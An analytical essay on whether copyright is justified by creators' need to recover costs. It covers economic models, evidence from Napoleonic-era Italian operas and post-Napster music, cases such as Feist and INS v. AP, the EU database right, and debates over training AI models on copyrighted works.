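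Even for new works, the extra twenty years were worth very little. If an author publishes a book thirty years before she dies, the extension gives her heirs income from the eighty-first to the hundredth year after publication. At $1,000 a year, that comes to $20,000. But at an interest rate of 5%, that money is worth about $250 on the day she publishes, which is unlikely to affect whether she writes the book.

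Paying this author may still encourage others to write, but her own financial accounts are only weak evidence of what they will decide.

### Landes and Posner's model

Landes and Posner turned the argument into a model with these variables:

- *z* is the strength of protection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It covers how long the right lasts, how much it forbids and how well owners can enforce it.
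- *x* is the number of copies the author sells. Copiers supply the rest of the demand, and they supply less as *z* rises.
- *R* = (*p* − *c*)*x* is the author's gross profit before subtracting the creation cost, with *p* and *c* again the price and the marginal cost of a copy.
- *e*(*z*) is the creation cost, which rises with *z*.
- *N* is the number of works.

An author creates a work if

*R* ≥ *e*(*z*).

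Some authors have higher costs than others, so *N* grows until the last author just breaks even. Stronger protection raises *R* by keeping copiers out, but it also raises *e*(*z*) by making it more expensive to borrow from earlier works.

Suppose that, in the example, stronger protection for older books adds $12,000 in searches and licence fees to the $40,000 cost of the book. The book now costs $52,000 to create but earns only $50,000, so nobody writes it. Past some point, more protection means fewer works. Landes and Posner note that the very first authors had less reason to care about this effect, since they had no earlier works to borrow from.

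Even the level of protection that produces the most works is too high. Pollock (2007), in *Forever Minus a Day?*, proves this in a similar model. Let *W* be total welfare, which depends on the number of works and on the strength of protection. When protection rises slightly, welfare changes by

*N*′(*z*) · *W*<sub>N</sub> + *W*<sub>z</sub>.

The first term is the number of extra works times the value of one more. The second, which is negative, is the harm from reduced access to all the works. At the level of protection that produces the most works, a little more protection adds none, so *N*′(*z*) is zero and only the harm remains. Society would therefore be better off with less protection and slightly fewer works.

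These models use the cost of creating a work to measure what society gives up to get it. If a novelist could have earned $40,000 as an engineer, society loses roughly $40,000 worth of engineering when she writes instead. Lunney objects that this holds only if other markets work well. If engineers are paid much less than their work is worth, for example, society gives up more than $40,000, and a book that looks worth its cost may not be.

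### Recovering costs without copyright

In *The Uneasy Case for Copyright*, Stephen Breyer (1970), who later became a Supreme Court justice, questioned whether publishers needed copyright to cover their costs. Focusing on books, he could not conclude that copyright should be abolished, but he argued that extending it was unnecessary and harmful. Abramowicz (2012) credits the article with the standard account of the benefits of abolition: lower prices, wider distribution, and less spending on finding copyright owners and negotiating with them.

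Breyer's case depends heavily on lead time, the period before a copier's edition reaches the shops. The book that cost $40,000 to create makes $10 a copy, so if 4,000 of its 5,000 copies sell before a rival edition appears, the publisher recovers the whole creation cost without any legal right. A publisher can also threaten to bring out a "fighting edition", priced so low that a copier would lose money. If copiers believe the threat, the publisher may never have to carry it out.

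Other creators earn money before or alongside the sale of copies. Lunney mentions lawyers who write briefs for clients, agencies that write advertising jingles, and scientists who publish grant-funded research. Musicians sell concert tickets. Landes and Posner add that a professor who publishes may get a higher salary, and that some authors mainly want prestige.

Income of this kind reduces how much copyright has to provide. If the writer can expect the $40,000 book to lead to an extra $15,000 from lectures, copyright needs to bring in only $25,000. The incentive argument therefore depends on the part of the creation cost that the creator cannot recover elsewhere, which may be much smaller than the full amount.

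Landes and Posner doubted that these methods could replace copyright. Copying had become faster and better, which reduced lead time. Publishing did flourish in England for centuries before the first copyright statute, but making copies was then a larger share of the total cost, so copiers saved less by not having to create the work. They also expected that without copyright, publishers would keep publication dates secret, authors would circulate their work privately, and everyone would have more reason to produce fads that sell out before a copier can react.

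Their point about speed is much stronger now than it was in 1989. Someone can copy an e-book in seconds, so a novelist who relied on lead time would have almost none. But a musician's concerts are about as hard to copy as they ever were. Breyer relied on existing literature and collected no new data, and answering the question requires evidence about what creators do when protection changes.

### Operas under Napoleon

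Some of the best evidence that copyright increases output comes from Italian opera. In 1801, Lombardy and Venetia, which Napoleon's army had conquered, adopted French copyright law. The law gave composers exclusive rights for life and their heirs the same rights for ten more years. Other Italian states came under French rule after 1804 and received France's new civil code, which did not include copyright. So some states got copyright and others did not, for military reasons unrelated to music.

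For *Copyright and Creativity* (2020), Giorcelli and Moser collected records of 2,598 operas from eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900. They compared how output changed after 1801 in the two states with copyright and in the others.

| New operas per state per year | Until 1801 | After 1801 |
|---|---|---|
| Lombardy and Venetia | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Other Italian states | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Opera output rose everywhere, but by much more where composers had copyright. After adjusting for lasting differences between states and for changes common to all of them, Giorcelli and Moser estimate that copyright led to 2.2 extra operas a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.4. Using a method designed for small counts, they estimate 1.1 extra operas a year. They still found a 66% increase when they left out Milan and Venice, the two big musical centres.

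The quality of operas seems to have improved too. Before 1801, Lombardy and Venetia produced about 0.1 operas a year that were listed in a standard reference book of notable performances. Afterward they produced 0.6, while the other states rose only from 0.1 to 0.2. Giorcelli and Moser found no composers moving from the other states to the two with copyright, so the other states did not simply lose their talent to them. Some Italians working in France and Austria did return home.

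Before the copyright law, a theatre paid a composer once for a new opera, and other theatres could bribe a copyist for the score. Afterwards, composers could charge for repeat performances. The extra money seems to have mattered even to famous composers. Rossini, annoyed at what theatres paid him, threatened to fill his operas with recycled pieces that had nothing new "but the variations".

The study supports the idea that people create more when they expect to earn more from their work. It supports the Stationers' argument about prices less directly, because composers were already recovering their costs through commissions, and operas existed without copyright. Lunney adds that a rival theatre still had to hire an orchestra and singers, so copying an opera saved much less than copying a book or a recording.

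Giorcelli and Moser found that longer terms did not have the same benefit. When Italian states later extended copyright beyond the composer's life plus ten years, output, if anything, fell. One likely reason is that few operas stayed popular long enough for the extra years to matter. Only 156 of the 2,598 operas were for sale on Amazon as complete recordings in 2014.

Longer terms did cost British readers money. *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship* (MacGarvie and Moser, 2014) reports that a law of 1814 extended copyright from 28 years to the rest of the author's life, and from 14 to 28 years for books by dead authors. *Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) used the larger increase for dead authors to measure the effect on prices, and found that doubling the length of copyright was associated with a price rise of roughly 50%. The longer term could not encourage dead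 authors to write more. A living author might earn slightly more by selling a right that would outlast her, but readers paid more for existing books without getting any new ones in return.

### Music after file-sharing

Recorded music offers a test in the other direction. From 1999, services such as Napster let people copy songs for free, and record companies could do little to stop them. Lunney reports that annual revenue from recorded music fell by $13 billion between 1999 and 2013, while concert revenue rose by only $2.8 billion. If musicians had needed the lost money to cover their costs, the supply of good music should have fallen.

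The economist Joel Waldfogel tested this in a 2012 article. He built three measures of the quality of new music, because a count of new albums wouldn't show how many were bad. One used critics' retrospective lists of the best music. The other two used sales and radio play, on the reasoning that if songs from 1975 were better than songs from 1985, they would sell more and be played more when they were the same age. None of the three showed a decline after Napster, and the two based on sales and radio play suggested an improvement.

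Lunney, who wrote some of the other studies of this period, finds this evidence more persuasive than the evidence from operas, partly because recordings are easy to copy. About half a dozen studies found no sign that file-sharing reduced musical output. People also got far more music. Lunney estimates that listeners made over twelve billion unauthorised copies in 2013, while album sales peaked at one billion in 1999.

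However, musicians' costs were falling at the same time. Cheap software replaced much of the recording studio, and the internet replaced shipping discs by truck. In Landes and Posner's terms, *R* and *e*(*z*) both fell, and a musician could still break even. The studies suggest that the protection left after Napster was enough for music at these lower costs, but not that musicians would have carried on if recording had stayed as expensive as it was in 1980.

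Films may be different. A study of Bollywood by Rahul Telang and Joel Waldfogel offers some evidence that film production suffered when video recorders made copying easier after 1985 and recovered with stronger enforcement from around 2000. Lunney is not fully convinced, because Indian mall developers were building new cinemas in the same years and wanted films to bring in customers.

### Hits and marginal works

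Lunney also argues that copyright is a wasteful way to help works that would barely break even, because most of the money goes to the most popular works. The top 10% of albums account for 98.5% of sales, and the top 10% of authors in the United Kingdom receive 70% of royalties. Suppose one song has a billion streams and another, just short of covering its cost, has 15,000. If copyright raises the payment per stream enough to give the smaller song one more dollar, it also gives the hit about $66,667, which its makers did not need.

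Markets like this may even attract too many creators. If listeners slightly prefer a new star to the old one, the new star can take nearly all the old one's income while giving listeners only slightly more pleasure. The reward for winning is then much larger than the benefit to the public. Lunney suggests that the right policy might be a tax on superstars.

The $66,667 looks less wasteful if we consider a songwriter before she has written anything. She doesn't know whether she will have the hit or the song with 15,000 streams, and the chance of the hit may be why she starts. This argument is weaker for famous songwriters. They already expect a large audience, and extra income probably leads them to make very little extra music.

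The evidence supports having some copyright more clearly than it supports the current amount. Lunney concludes that society would be better off with less, but acknowledges that no study has measured copyright's overall effect on welfare. Using data on books and recordings, Pollock estimates that the best length for copyright is about fourteen years, far shorter than the current term. This estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly works lose their appeal and how strongly creators respond to income.

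### What happens when creation gets cheaper

If copyright exists so that creators can recover their costs, lower costs would seem to call for less copyright. Suppose new software cuts the cost of creating the $40,000 book to $10,000. With the same buyers, the lowest price at which the publisher recovers its costs falls from $7.53 to $3.06. A right that lets the publisher charge $12 then goes further beyond what cost recovery requires than it did before.

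Pollock reached this conclusion formally in 2007, when production costs were falling mainly because of the internet and cheaper computers and cameras. The conclusion holds only under certain conditions. When works are cheaper to produce, each new one also brings a larger net benefit, which is a reason to want more of them. Pollock thought this effect was unlikely to outweigh the others but could not rule it out.

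Pollock also assumes that protection leads to fewer additional works when costs are low. That seems plausible in general, but the example shows how it could fail. If the software cuts every creation cost by three-quarters, the $100,000 book costs $25,000, which is low enough for copyright to make the difference in whether it gets written. Whether cheaper creation weakens the case for copyright therefore depends on how many books of each kind there are. It also depends on whether the cost of copying falls, because creators may then need more protection.

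Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, take the argument much further. An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude can write a poem for about one cent. Works that cost this little don't need copyright, since there is almost no cost to recover. Goldstein and Salib then extend the argument to works by people:

1. The public grants creators a monopoly because it wants the works and creators must recover their costs.
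2. If AI can produce works that are as good for much less, the public can have such works without granting the monopoly.
3. So the reason for giving people copyright in works that compete with AI disappears.

They did not think this had happened yet for all writing. In October 2025 they still saw clear value in protecting human authors, because they thought the best people wrote much better than AI, especially at the length of a novel. They also allow for an exception if AI could imitate every style of poetry but never invent one, since the public would still need human poets to have a reason to invent. The same might be true if producing original work with AI turned out to be expensive. Even then, they say, the law could protect only works that are provably new, or AI companies could hire people to make them.

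The second premise depends on what "as good" means. A reader who wants any detective story for a train journey may be happy with one made for a few cents, but someone who has waited four years for a particular author's next novel will not be. People also value some works, such as war memoirs, because a person wrote them.

Copyright stops other people from copying a novel, but it doesn't stop them from selling a different one. If AI-made novels are just as good and cost ten cents, a human novelist can't charge $12 even with copyright. Her copyright then does little to encourage her, but it also does little harm, because readers who won't pay her price have something equally good to read. If AI-made novels are not as good, she can still charge more than the marginal cost, and the original argument for letting her recover her creation cost still applies. So the argument shows that copyright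 may become useless for some human works, but not that the public would gain much by abolishing it.

A novelist who needs three years to write a book without AI still needs them when AI can produce writing cheaply. Whether society should want her to spend that time depends on what the book would give readers that they could not get elsewhere. Under the incentive theory, working more slowly does not by itself give her a special claim.

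### Moral rights, and the cost of investment

The legal scholar Catanzaro agrees that AI undermines the incentive theory but draws the opposite conclusion. Catanzaro argues that as automated works become almost free and replace human ones in the market, copyright should rest instead on moral rights, such as the rights to be named as a work's author, to object when someone mutilates it, and to consent to its use. These rights protect the connection between a person and a work, which does not weaken when a machine can make something similar very cheaply.

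Relying on moral rights avoids the problem with falling costs, because those rights never depended on cost. A poet who wrote for two minutes has as much right to have her name on the poem as a novelist has after three years. But a right to be named doesn't help the novelist pay for those three years. If the right to consent lets an author refuse all copying unless she is paid, it brings back most of ordinary copyright, including the higher prices. Its defenders must then explain why readers should pay those prices, and they would probably have to appeal to what creators deserve or to respect for them as people.

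Catanzaro also doubts that encouraging authors was ever copyright's real purpose, and argues that American copyright began largely as economic policy. In the 1790s, American labour was expensive, roads were poor, and books printed in England were often cheaper than those printed at home. Publishers therefore had little reason to invest in presses and distribution without the monopoly that copyright gave them.

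The legal scholar Julie Cohen has made the related argument that copyright today mainly serves to bring capital and organisation into the business of exploiting creative work. People write poems and songs for many reasons, and some would do it for nothing. But investors in an $80 million film generally want their money back, and if they don't expect to get it, they can invest in something else, such as office buildings.

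In Cohen's view, copyright mainly needs to cover the costs of publishers, studios and record companies, and creators' hours matter mainly when somebody has to pay for them. This would help explain why music survived file-sharing so well, since a band can make an album with little outside money. If so, AI could also weaken the case for copyright most in the expensive fields where that case has been strongest. Catanzaro describes an AI-made music video, with an imitation of Kanye West, that took two people seven days but cost only $30, so they did not need an investor.

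## How copyright law has treated effort and expense

Publishers and film companies would have a simpler case if the law protected whatever was expensive to produce, and at times it has come close. From the 1860s, English and then American courts gave copyright to people who had worked hard to collect facts. Since 1996, the European Union has given database makers a right that depends on how much they invested.

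### Directories and the sweat of the brow

A directory is useful because it is complete and accurate, which leaves little room for creativity. The compiler's contribution is mostly work. The Second Circuit's *Jeweler's Circular Pub. Co. v. Keystone Pub. Co* (1922) is the best-known American decision to hold that work is enough. (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states.)

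In one case, a court thought that "industrious collection" was enough for copyright in a compilation, even without literary skill or originality. A publisher that sold a directory of jewellers' trademarks for $5 complained that a rival had taken much of it for an index, which the rival lent to the trade free of charge. The court assumed that nobody could get copyright in a single trademark, but thought that a collection of 1,250 of them could still be protected. The judge's example of industrious collection was a man who goes through the streets of a town and writes down every inhabitant's name, occupation and street number.

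Lawyers call this the sweat of the brow doctrine. The Second Circuit relied on English cases, starting with *Kelly v. Morris* in 1866. The defendant had copied a competitor's directory and then sent canvassers to check the entries. When nobody was home, he reprinted the old entry. The judge ruled that he had to collect the information himself, just as the maker of a road book must "count the milestones for himself". He could use the earlier book only to check results he had already reached. In a later case, another English judge held that a copier was liable even if every trader whose name he reprinted had given permission and paid him.

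These judges objected, much as Gordon does in the story of the wild apples, that the copier uses someone else's work to save himself the trouble. But their rule makes people repeat work that someone has already done. Suppose it costs $30,000 to visit every house in a town. A second publisher must spend another $30,000, and if both do the job properly, their lists will be the same, so society will have paid $60,000 for one set of facts.

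A supporter of the incentive theory could answer that the first publisher might never have visited the houses without this rule. That may be true of some directories, but the doctrine didn't require compilers to prove it. A compiler who would have published anyway had the same right as one who could barely cover the cost.

### News that cost money to gather

In the US Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918), the majority protected expense without relying on copyright. The Associated Press (AP) gathered news for about 950 daily papers, which shared its costs of roughly $3.5 million a year. International News Service (INS), a rival agency, spent more than $2 million a year and served about 400 papers. During the First World War, foreign governments stopped INS from gathering news in their countries and from using their cables. INS took some of its news from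 AP's bulletin boards and from early editions of AP members' papers. Because the sun rises earlier in New York than in California, INS could telegraph a story west in time for its papers there to print it as early as AP's members did.

AP had not copyrighted its reports, and the majority agreed that nobody could own the facts in them. It also assumed that AP lost any rights against the public once a paper had printed the news. But it treated fresh news as "quasi property" between the two competitors, because both spent money to gather it and made their living by selling it. The majority wrote that INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". It also argued that such copying could weaken the incentive to gather news. No small group of papers could afford AP's service alone, so if rivals could resell every story after its first appearance, the service might cost more than it brought in.

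AP won only partly because of its expense. INS was also a direct competitor, selling the news while it still had commercial value. A reader could repeat a story to anyone, and even a rival agency could treat a story as a tip, investigate it, and sell what it found.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would have given AP much less. He denied that labour, or even genius, gives anyone an exclusive right to a published combination of words. He thought INS's wrong was to imply that it had gathered the news itself, which it could correct by crediting AP.

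Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He called the injustice of copying the news obvious, but did not think this gave AP a legal right to stop it. He wrote that a product of the mind had never become property merely because it cost money to make and others would pay for it. Published knowledge and ideas are "free as the air to common use", he wrote, with exceptions such as patents and copyright. He also listed ways in which businesses lawfully profit from a rival's spending. A company may follow a pioneer into a new market and sell to customers whom the pioneer spent money to find. A manufacturer that makes a town famous for its product must accept competitors who move there to benefit from the name.

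These examples are a serious problem for the majority, because they involve direct competitors too. The majority's best reply is probably its argument about incentives. A pioneer can usually still make money after rivals arrive, but a news agency may not be able to if rivals resell its reports within the hour. This is reasonable, but it makes AP's claim depend on what copying would do to the service, so the $3.5 million matters only because AP has to earn it back.

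Brandeis also thought that judges were badly placed to design such a right. If INS lost access to AP's war news, 400 papers and their readers would suffer for a dispute between INS and foreign governments. Those papers could not count on joining AP, because a new member needed the votes of four-fifths of the existing members or the approval of the directors. A legislature could investigate these problems before choosing a solution. It could refuse protection, as a Senate committee had recommended in 1884 when considering a bill to give newspapers eight hours of exclusive rights. It could also allow damages but no injunctions, or protect a news agency only if the agency agreed to supply every paper at a reasonable price.

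Any right based on cost raises the problem of how to set its limits. A court can tell from AP's $3.5 million in spending who paid for the news, but not how long the right should last, whom it should bind, or whether the owner should have to license it.

The decision has had less influence than one would expect from its language. It rested on a general federal common law that the Supreme Court abandoned in 1938, though some states have kept versions of the rule. In 1997 a federal appeals court limited New York's version to cases much like AP's. Under that ruling, the claimant must have gathered time-sensitive information at a cost, and a direct competitor must be free-riding on it. The free-riding must reduce the incentive to provide the service so much that it threatens the service's existence or quality.

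### *Feist* and the telephone listings

American courts continued to disagree about sweat of the brow until the US Supreme Court decided *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural was the only telephone company in its part of northwest Kansas. State regulations required it to publish an annual directory, which it gave away and funded by selling yellow pages advertisements. Its white pages listed about 7,700 subscribers with their towns and numbers.

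Feist published larger directories, also free, and competed with Rural for advertisers. It offered to pay the telephone companies in 11 service areas for their listings, which it would combine in one directory. Only Rural refused, and a lower court later found that it did so to extend its telephone monopoly to yellow pages advertising.

Feist used Rural's listings anyway. It discarded several thousand from outside its area and hired people to check the remaining 4,935, often adding a street address. Even so, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious listings that Rural had inserted to catch copiers.

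Rural argued that Feist should have collected the information itself by going door to door or telephoning people. This was the rule from *Kelly v. Morris*. Two lower courts sided with Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed them without a dissent.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion starts from an apparent contradiction: nobody can copyright a fact, yet people can copyright collections made up entirely of facts. The opinion resolves this in four steps.

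1. The Constitution lets Congress give exclusive rights to "Authors" in their "Writings". In two cases from 1879 and 1884, the Court had read these words as requiring originality.
2. A work is original if its author created it independently and showed at least a little creativity. It need not be new.
3. Facts are never original, because people discover them and do not create them. A census taker, for instance, does not create the population figures.
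4. A compiler may still be original in choosing and arranging facts. Copyright then covers the choice and arrangement, and anyone else may use the facts.

Rural's white pages failed this test. The company listed every subscriber's most basic information in alphabetical order, an arrangement O'Connor called "practically inevitable". State law may even have dictated which details to include. O'Connor wrote that Rural had put in enough effort to make the directory useful but not enough creativity to make it original.

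O'Connor also explained that effort could not replace creativity, because the sweat of the brow doctrine had given compilers control over the facts themselves and made later authors repeat research needlessly. The opinion acknowledges that it may seem unfair for others to use a compiler's work without paying, but treats this as an essential part of copyright, whose main purpose is to promote progress rather than reward labour. Congress had moved in the same direction in 1976, when it wrote "original works of authorship" into the Copyright Act.

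### What *Feist* leaves of the argument from cost

Since *Feist*, the cost of making a work has not been enough to earn it copyright in the United States. If a company spends $10 million measuring the depth of every lake in Canada and lists the results alphabetically, anyone may copy the figures. Cost is not necessary either, since the twelve lines the poet wrote in two minutes are easily creative enough. The US Supreme Court called the required level of creativity extremely low and expected the vast majority of works to meet it, although parties still litigate borderline cases such as the Westlaw headnotes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*.

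The Court rejected effort as a test for who gets copyright. It did not attack the idea that copyright helps creators recover their costs, though creators sometimes read the decision that way and developers sometimes welcome it for the same reason. The purpose O'Connor gives for copyright, promoting progress, fits the incentive theory well.

Supporters of the incentive theory have good reasons to accept a test that ignores cost. If protection depended on spending, courts would have to examine creators' accounts, and creators would benefit from inflating them. The accounts would also be misleading, because the income from a song that took an hour may have to cover the cost of two hundred that failed. And as the earlier example of the three books showed, a high cost does not prove that a work needed copyright.

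Rural almost certainly did not need copyright as an incentive to produce its directory. State regulations required the company to publish one, advertisers covered the expense, and customers gave their names and addresses when they applied for a telephone. So an economist who cared only about incentives would probably have decided the case the same way.

The lake survey is a harder case because if a rival can copy the figures on the day they appear, the company may never do the measuring, and everyone who needed the figures would be worse off. The company might still cover its costs by selling subscriptions under contract or by updating the figures faster than rivals can copy them, but some useful surveys would probably not happen. Under *Feist*, copyright does not stop rivals from copying the figures, and because the originality requirement comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot remove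 it by amending the Copyright Act. The opinion does quote a leading treatise as saying that unfair competition law may sometimes protect research. Between the late 1990s and 2003, members of Congress proposed several laws to protect databases, but none passed.

The decision also leaves the moral question open. O'Connor denied that she was belittling Rural's efforts and quoted an old judgment that hard work may deserve "great praise" even if copyright does not reward it. A follower of Locke could accept the decision as a statement of American law and still think Feist owed Rural something.

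### The European database right

The EU's Database Directive of 1996 took a different approach. It requires member states to give copyright to databases whose selection or arrangement is original, much as American law does, but it also adds a separate right that covers even databases with no originality. The preamble's reason, which the London Stationers would have recognised, is that making a database takes considerable money and work, while copying one costs a fraction as much.

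To get the right, the maker must show a "substantial investment" of money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The maker can then stop others from copying or republishing all or a substantial part of the database for fifteen years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term. The right goes to whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, so a subcontractor who types in every entry does not get it.

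In practice, the right is narrower than this suggests, because the EU's highest court has limited both which costs count and what copying a maker can stop.

**Which costs count.** The British Horseracing Board (BHB) organised British racing and kept a database of races and horses. Maintaining it cost about £4 million a year and involved around 80 employees, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. BHB sued the bookmaker William Hill for showing details of the day's races on its betting website. William Hill had got the details from newspapers and from an information service that drew on BHB's database. The court decided the case in November 2004, along with three others about the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues.

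The European Court of Justice's *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), its press summary of the four judgments, explains the distinction they all depended on. Money spent on finding and collecting existing material counts as investment, but money spent on creating the material does not. BHB was creating data when it chose the date, time and place of a race and settled which horses would run. Its pre-race checks on the horse, owner and jockey took place while it was creating the list, so they did not count as verifying a database. BHB's database as a whole was protected, but the details William Hill took had required no investment apart from the work of creating them, so they were not a substantial part of the database. The court found no qualifying investment at all in the football leagues' fixture lists.

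The day after the European ruling, Cobb and Stevenson (2004) reported in *Racing* that it had wrecked the board's plans for funding the sport. William Hill later won its appeal in England.

Excluding the cost of creation makes sense as a policy about incentives, even though copyright usually protects creation. Football leagues have to schedule their matches, and they would do so without any right in the list. A right over fixtures would also give the league a monopoly. A rival could not collect the same information independently, as *Kelly v. Morris* required, because a fixture does not exist until the league decides on it. Rural might also have had trouble claiming such a right in Europe, since it assigned the telephone numbers itself and its customers supplied the rest.

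The distinction also limits what creators can get from the database right. The directive covers collections of works as well as collections of facts, so a newspaper's online archive might qualify. But under the 2004 rule, the newspaper would have to rely on what it spent gathering, checking and organising the articles, not on the cost of writing them.

In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU limited which copying a database maker can stop. CV-Online ran a Latvian website where employers posted job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that copied several such sites to its own server, let people search them all at once, and linked to the original advertisements. The court held that Melons was extracting and reusing the contents of CV-Online's database, but that CV-Online could forbid this only if it endangered CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment.

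The Court of Justice of the EU reached this test by weighing the maker's interest in recovering its costs against other people's interest in using the information and building new products from it. It noted that search engines like Melons's make information easier to find and help competition. It left the Latvian court to decide whether CV-Online's investment was at risk.

Suppose a job site spends €200,000 a year on its database and earns €260,000 from employers. If a search engine sends it more visitors and its income rises to €280,000, it has no grounds to object. If people stop visiting and its income falls to €150,000, it can object. A fall to €220,000 is harder to judge, because the site has lost €40,000 but still covers its costs. Taken literally, the test seems to give it no remedy. But the court also describes the purpose of the right as securing a return on investment, and a national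 judge could reasonably read that to include some profit.

This rule follows the economic argument for cost recovery more closely than any other in this area. The maker must have spent a substantial amount on the kinds of work that count, and the copying must threaten the maker's ability to earn that money back. The drawback is that a developer cannot tell from a database alone whether copying it is lawful, because that depends partly on the owner's finances and on how customers will react.

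### Whether the database right worked

The database right was supposed to lead to the production of more databases. The European Commission, which had proposed the right, evaluated it in 2005 and found no proven effect on production. A trade directory listed 3,092 European databases in 1998, when the right was in force in the first countries, and 3,095 in 2004. A second evaluation in 2018 again found no proven effect. In *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0*, Derclaye and Husovec also call the results of the first two decades less than encouraging, and think that the CV-Online judgment changed the direction of the right.

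These figures are much weaker evidence than the study of Italian operas, because nearly every EU country adopted the database right at about the same time, leaving few similar countries to compare. Without the right, the number of European databases might have fallen. A count also gives a small list of suppliers the same weight as a vast legal archive. The United States is an imperfect comparison, because its technology companies had other advantages, but they continued to produce far more databases than European companies did after *Feist*, even though they had no such right.

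The EU's database right protects investment directly, for the reason that supporters of cost recovery give, but after twenty years there was little evidence that it had encouraged investment. It may still have encouraged some companies. One possible explanation is that many companies build databases because they need them for their own business, or can charge for access by using passwords and contracts. The EU's Data Act of 2023 narrowed the right further by excluding databases of data that connected products, such as cars and household appliances, generate in use.

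### Record and film producers

European law also protects investment without authorship in music and film. Record and film producers can stop others from copying their recordings and films, even if they created nothing themselves. These rights are separate from the copyrights of the songwriter and the screenwriter. Someone who arranges a recording of birdsong can be a record producer, although nobody composed or performed it. In the United States, by contrast, a sound recording has to be original, like any other work.

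EU legislators justified giving record and film producers these rights by the high cost and risk of production. But unlike the maker of a database, a producer does not have to prove a substantial investment to qualify, so a recording that cost $500 gets the same protection as one that cost $500,000.

The right also covers only the recorded sounds. With the songwriter's permission, another company can record the same song in the same style and at the same tempo without paying the first record company. Like the second mapmaker on the newly discovered island, it may produce almost the same result as long as it pays for the work itself, which here means hiring its own musicians and studio.

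## The argument that training turns works into a new product

A record company that hires its own band to re-record a song has paid for its own performance. An AI developer, by contrast, trains on books and pictures that other people made, but it can argue that it put so much work into them that the result is something new.

### A stronger version of the argument

The developer argues that works are inert and that training adds labour and capital, so the creator's cost gives no claim on the model. But copyright covers adaptations, even when they take labour and result in a new product. Someone who translates a novel into Finnish without permission may spend two years on it, and the novelist can still stop her from publishing the translation.

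Developers can repair the argument by saying more about what they take from a work:

1. Copyright lets creators control their expression. It does not entitle them to every benefit that other people get from a work.
2. Training uses works to find general patterns in language, sound or images, and nobody owns those patterns.
3. The developer turns the patterns into a model, which can do things that none of the works can do.
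4. So the developer owes creators nothing for training, as long as the model does not pass their expression on to users.

In this version of the argument, the translator needs permission because she gives readers the novelist's plot and characters, which a model does not do when it helps someone fill in a tax form.

However, this argument, like Bracha's, makes the developer's spending nearly irrelevant. Labour and capital matter only to other questions, such as who owns the model and how much of its earnings should go to creators.

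### Whether works are inert

Everyone who uses a work has to put in time or labor, since a closed book does nothing on its own. A reader spends ten hours on a novel. An orchestra needs sixty trained musicians and a week of rehearsals to perform a symphony. If the symphony is still under copyright, the orchestra also needs permission to perform it in public, and nobody thinks the composer's right is weaker because the music takes so much work to perform.

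The developer's other inputs are inert too. A chip does nothing without electricity and software. Copyhype, a copyright blog, points out that nobody objects to paying engineers, chip makers and power companies, and complains that only authors and other copyright owners have to defend asking for money. The comparison shows that an input can be inert and still have to be paid for. It doesn't show that developers should pay authors, because many developers can use the same novel at once, while a chip can serve only one at a time. Paying the novelist needs a different justification, such as encouraging the next book.

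Developers argue that because a trained model is new, it isn't the creator's work. Creators often agree that training builds a new product, but they take this as evidence that a company has used their work commercially. The Washington Examiner's *If AI needs your work to function, it's not 'fair use'* describes training as actively building a new product from copyrighted material, and concludes that creators should keep their rights if a system cannot function without that material.

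A developer's need for something does not by itself give anyone a right to payment. Language models also need English spelling and the fact that Paris is in France, but no one is owed payment for those. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls the opposite assumption the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy. In *AI copyright*, the essayist Gwern similarly criticizes artists who believe that harder work must make their output more valuable, or that a copyright owner should get a share whenever anyone benefits from a work. Creators can avoid this fallacy by arguing that developers use expression, which copyright protects.

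### Whether training takes expression or patterns

Lawyers call a use non-expressive if it doesn't put the work's expression in front of anyone to read or enjoy. Desai and Riedl (2024), in *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, find the logic of the non-expressive use argument sound when developers apply it to training software. But they add that large language models have exposed uncertainties in it, and that a good purpose does not excuse every way of obtaining a work. They think developers have a weak case for assuming they may use hundreds of thousands of illegally copied books. They suggest that libraries could help run a secure collection on which researchers train models without taking the books away. Prices would be low enough for wide access, and authors would receive a share.

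In 2024, the philosopher Shoemaker compared image generators to a journal written by a visitor to the Louvre. The visitor inspects every sculpture and describes in general terms their range of heights, their materials, motifs, curves and shadows, and how these features go together. A friend who wants to become a sculptor buys the journal. The journal is not a copy of any sculpture, and Shoemaker thinks an image generator is likewise not a copy of any of its training pictures.

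The visitor only looked at the sculptures, but developers copy files before training begins. A journal could also describe one statue so precisely that a mason could reproduce it. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) describes research in which image generators produced what were essentially low-resolution duplicates of training pictures, although this was uncommon. Language models can also reproduce works they were trained on, and *Training AI on User-Generated Content* reports that OpenAI calls this a rare bug.

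There is no sharp line between a pattern and a passage. That "beef" often follows "drink red wine with" is a fact about English. That the second half of a particular sentence follows the first half is also something a model can learn to predict, but it is the novelist's expression. Suppose a passage has 100 words, and a model that picks words according to its probabilities gives each correct next word a probability of *p*. The chance that it writes out the whole passage is

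*p*<sup>100</sup>.

If *p* is 0.3, the chance is about 5 in 10<sup>53</sup>. If *p* is 0.99, it is about 37%. The same training process produces models that have learned only how people generally write, which will be near the first figure, and models that have memorised the passage, which will be near the second.

The claim that training takes only patterns therefore seems right for most works but wrong for those a model has memorised. Developers can reduce memorisation, for example by removing duplicates from the data, but they have to test the model to find out whether any remains, because they can't infer that from how training works.

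### Goetze's stolen grain

Goetze attacks a different part of the developer's argument, the idea that adding labour gives someone a right to the result. Artists who protest against AI often call it theft. Goetze separates several things they might mean, and thinks their central complaint is about the theft of labour. AI doesn't literally steal the pictures, because the artists still have them, and some but not all of what it does is plagiarism.

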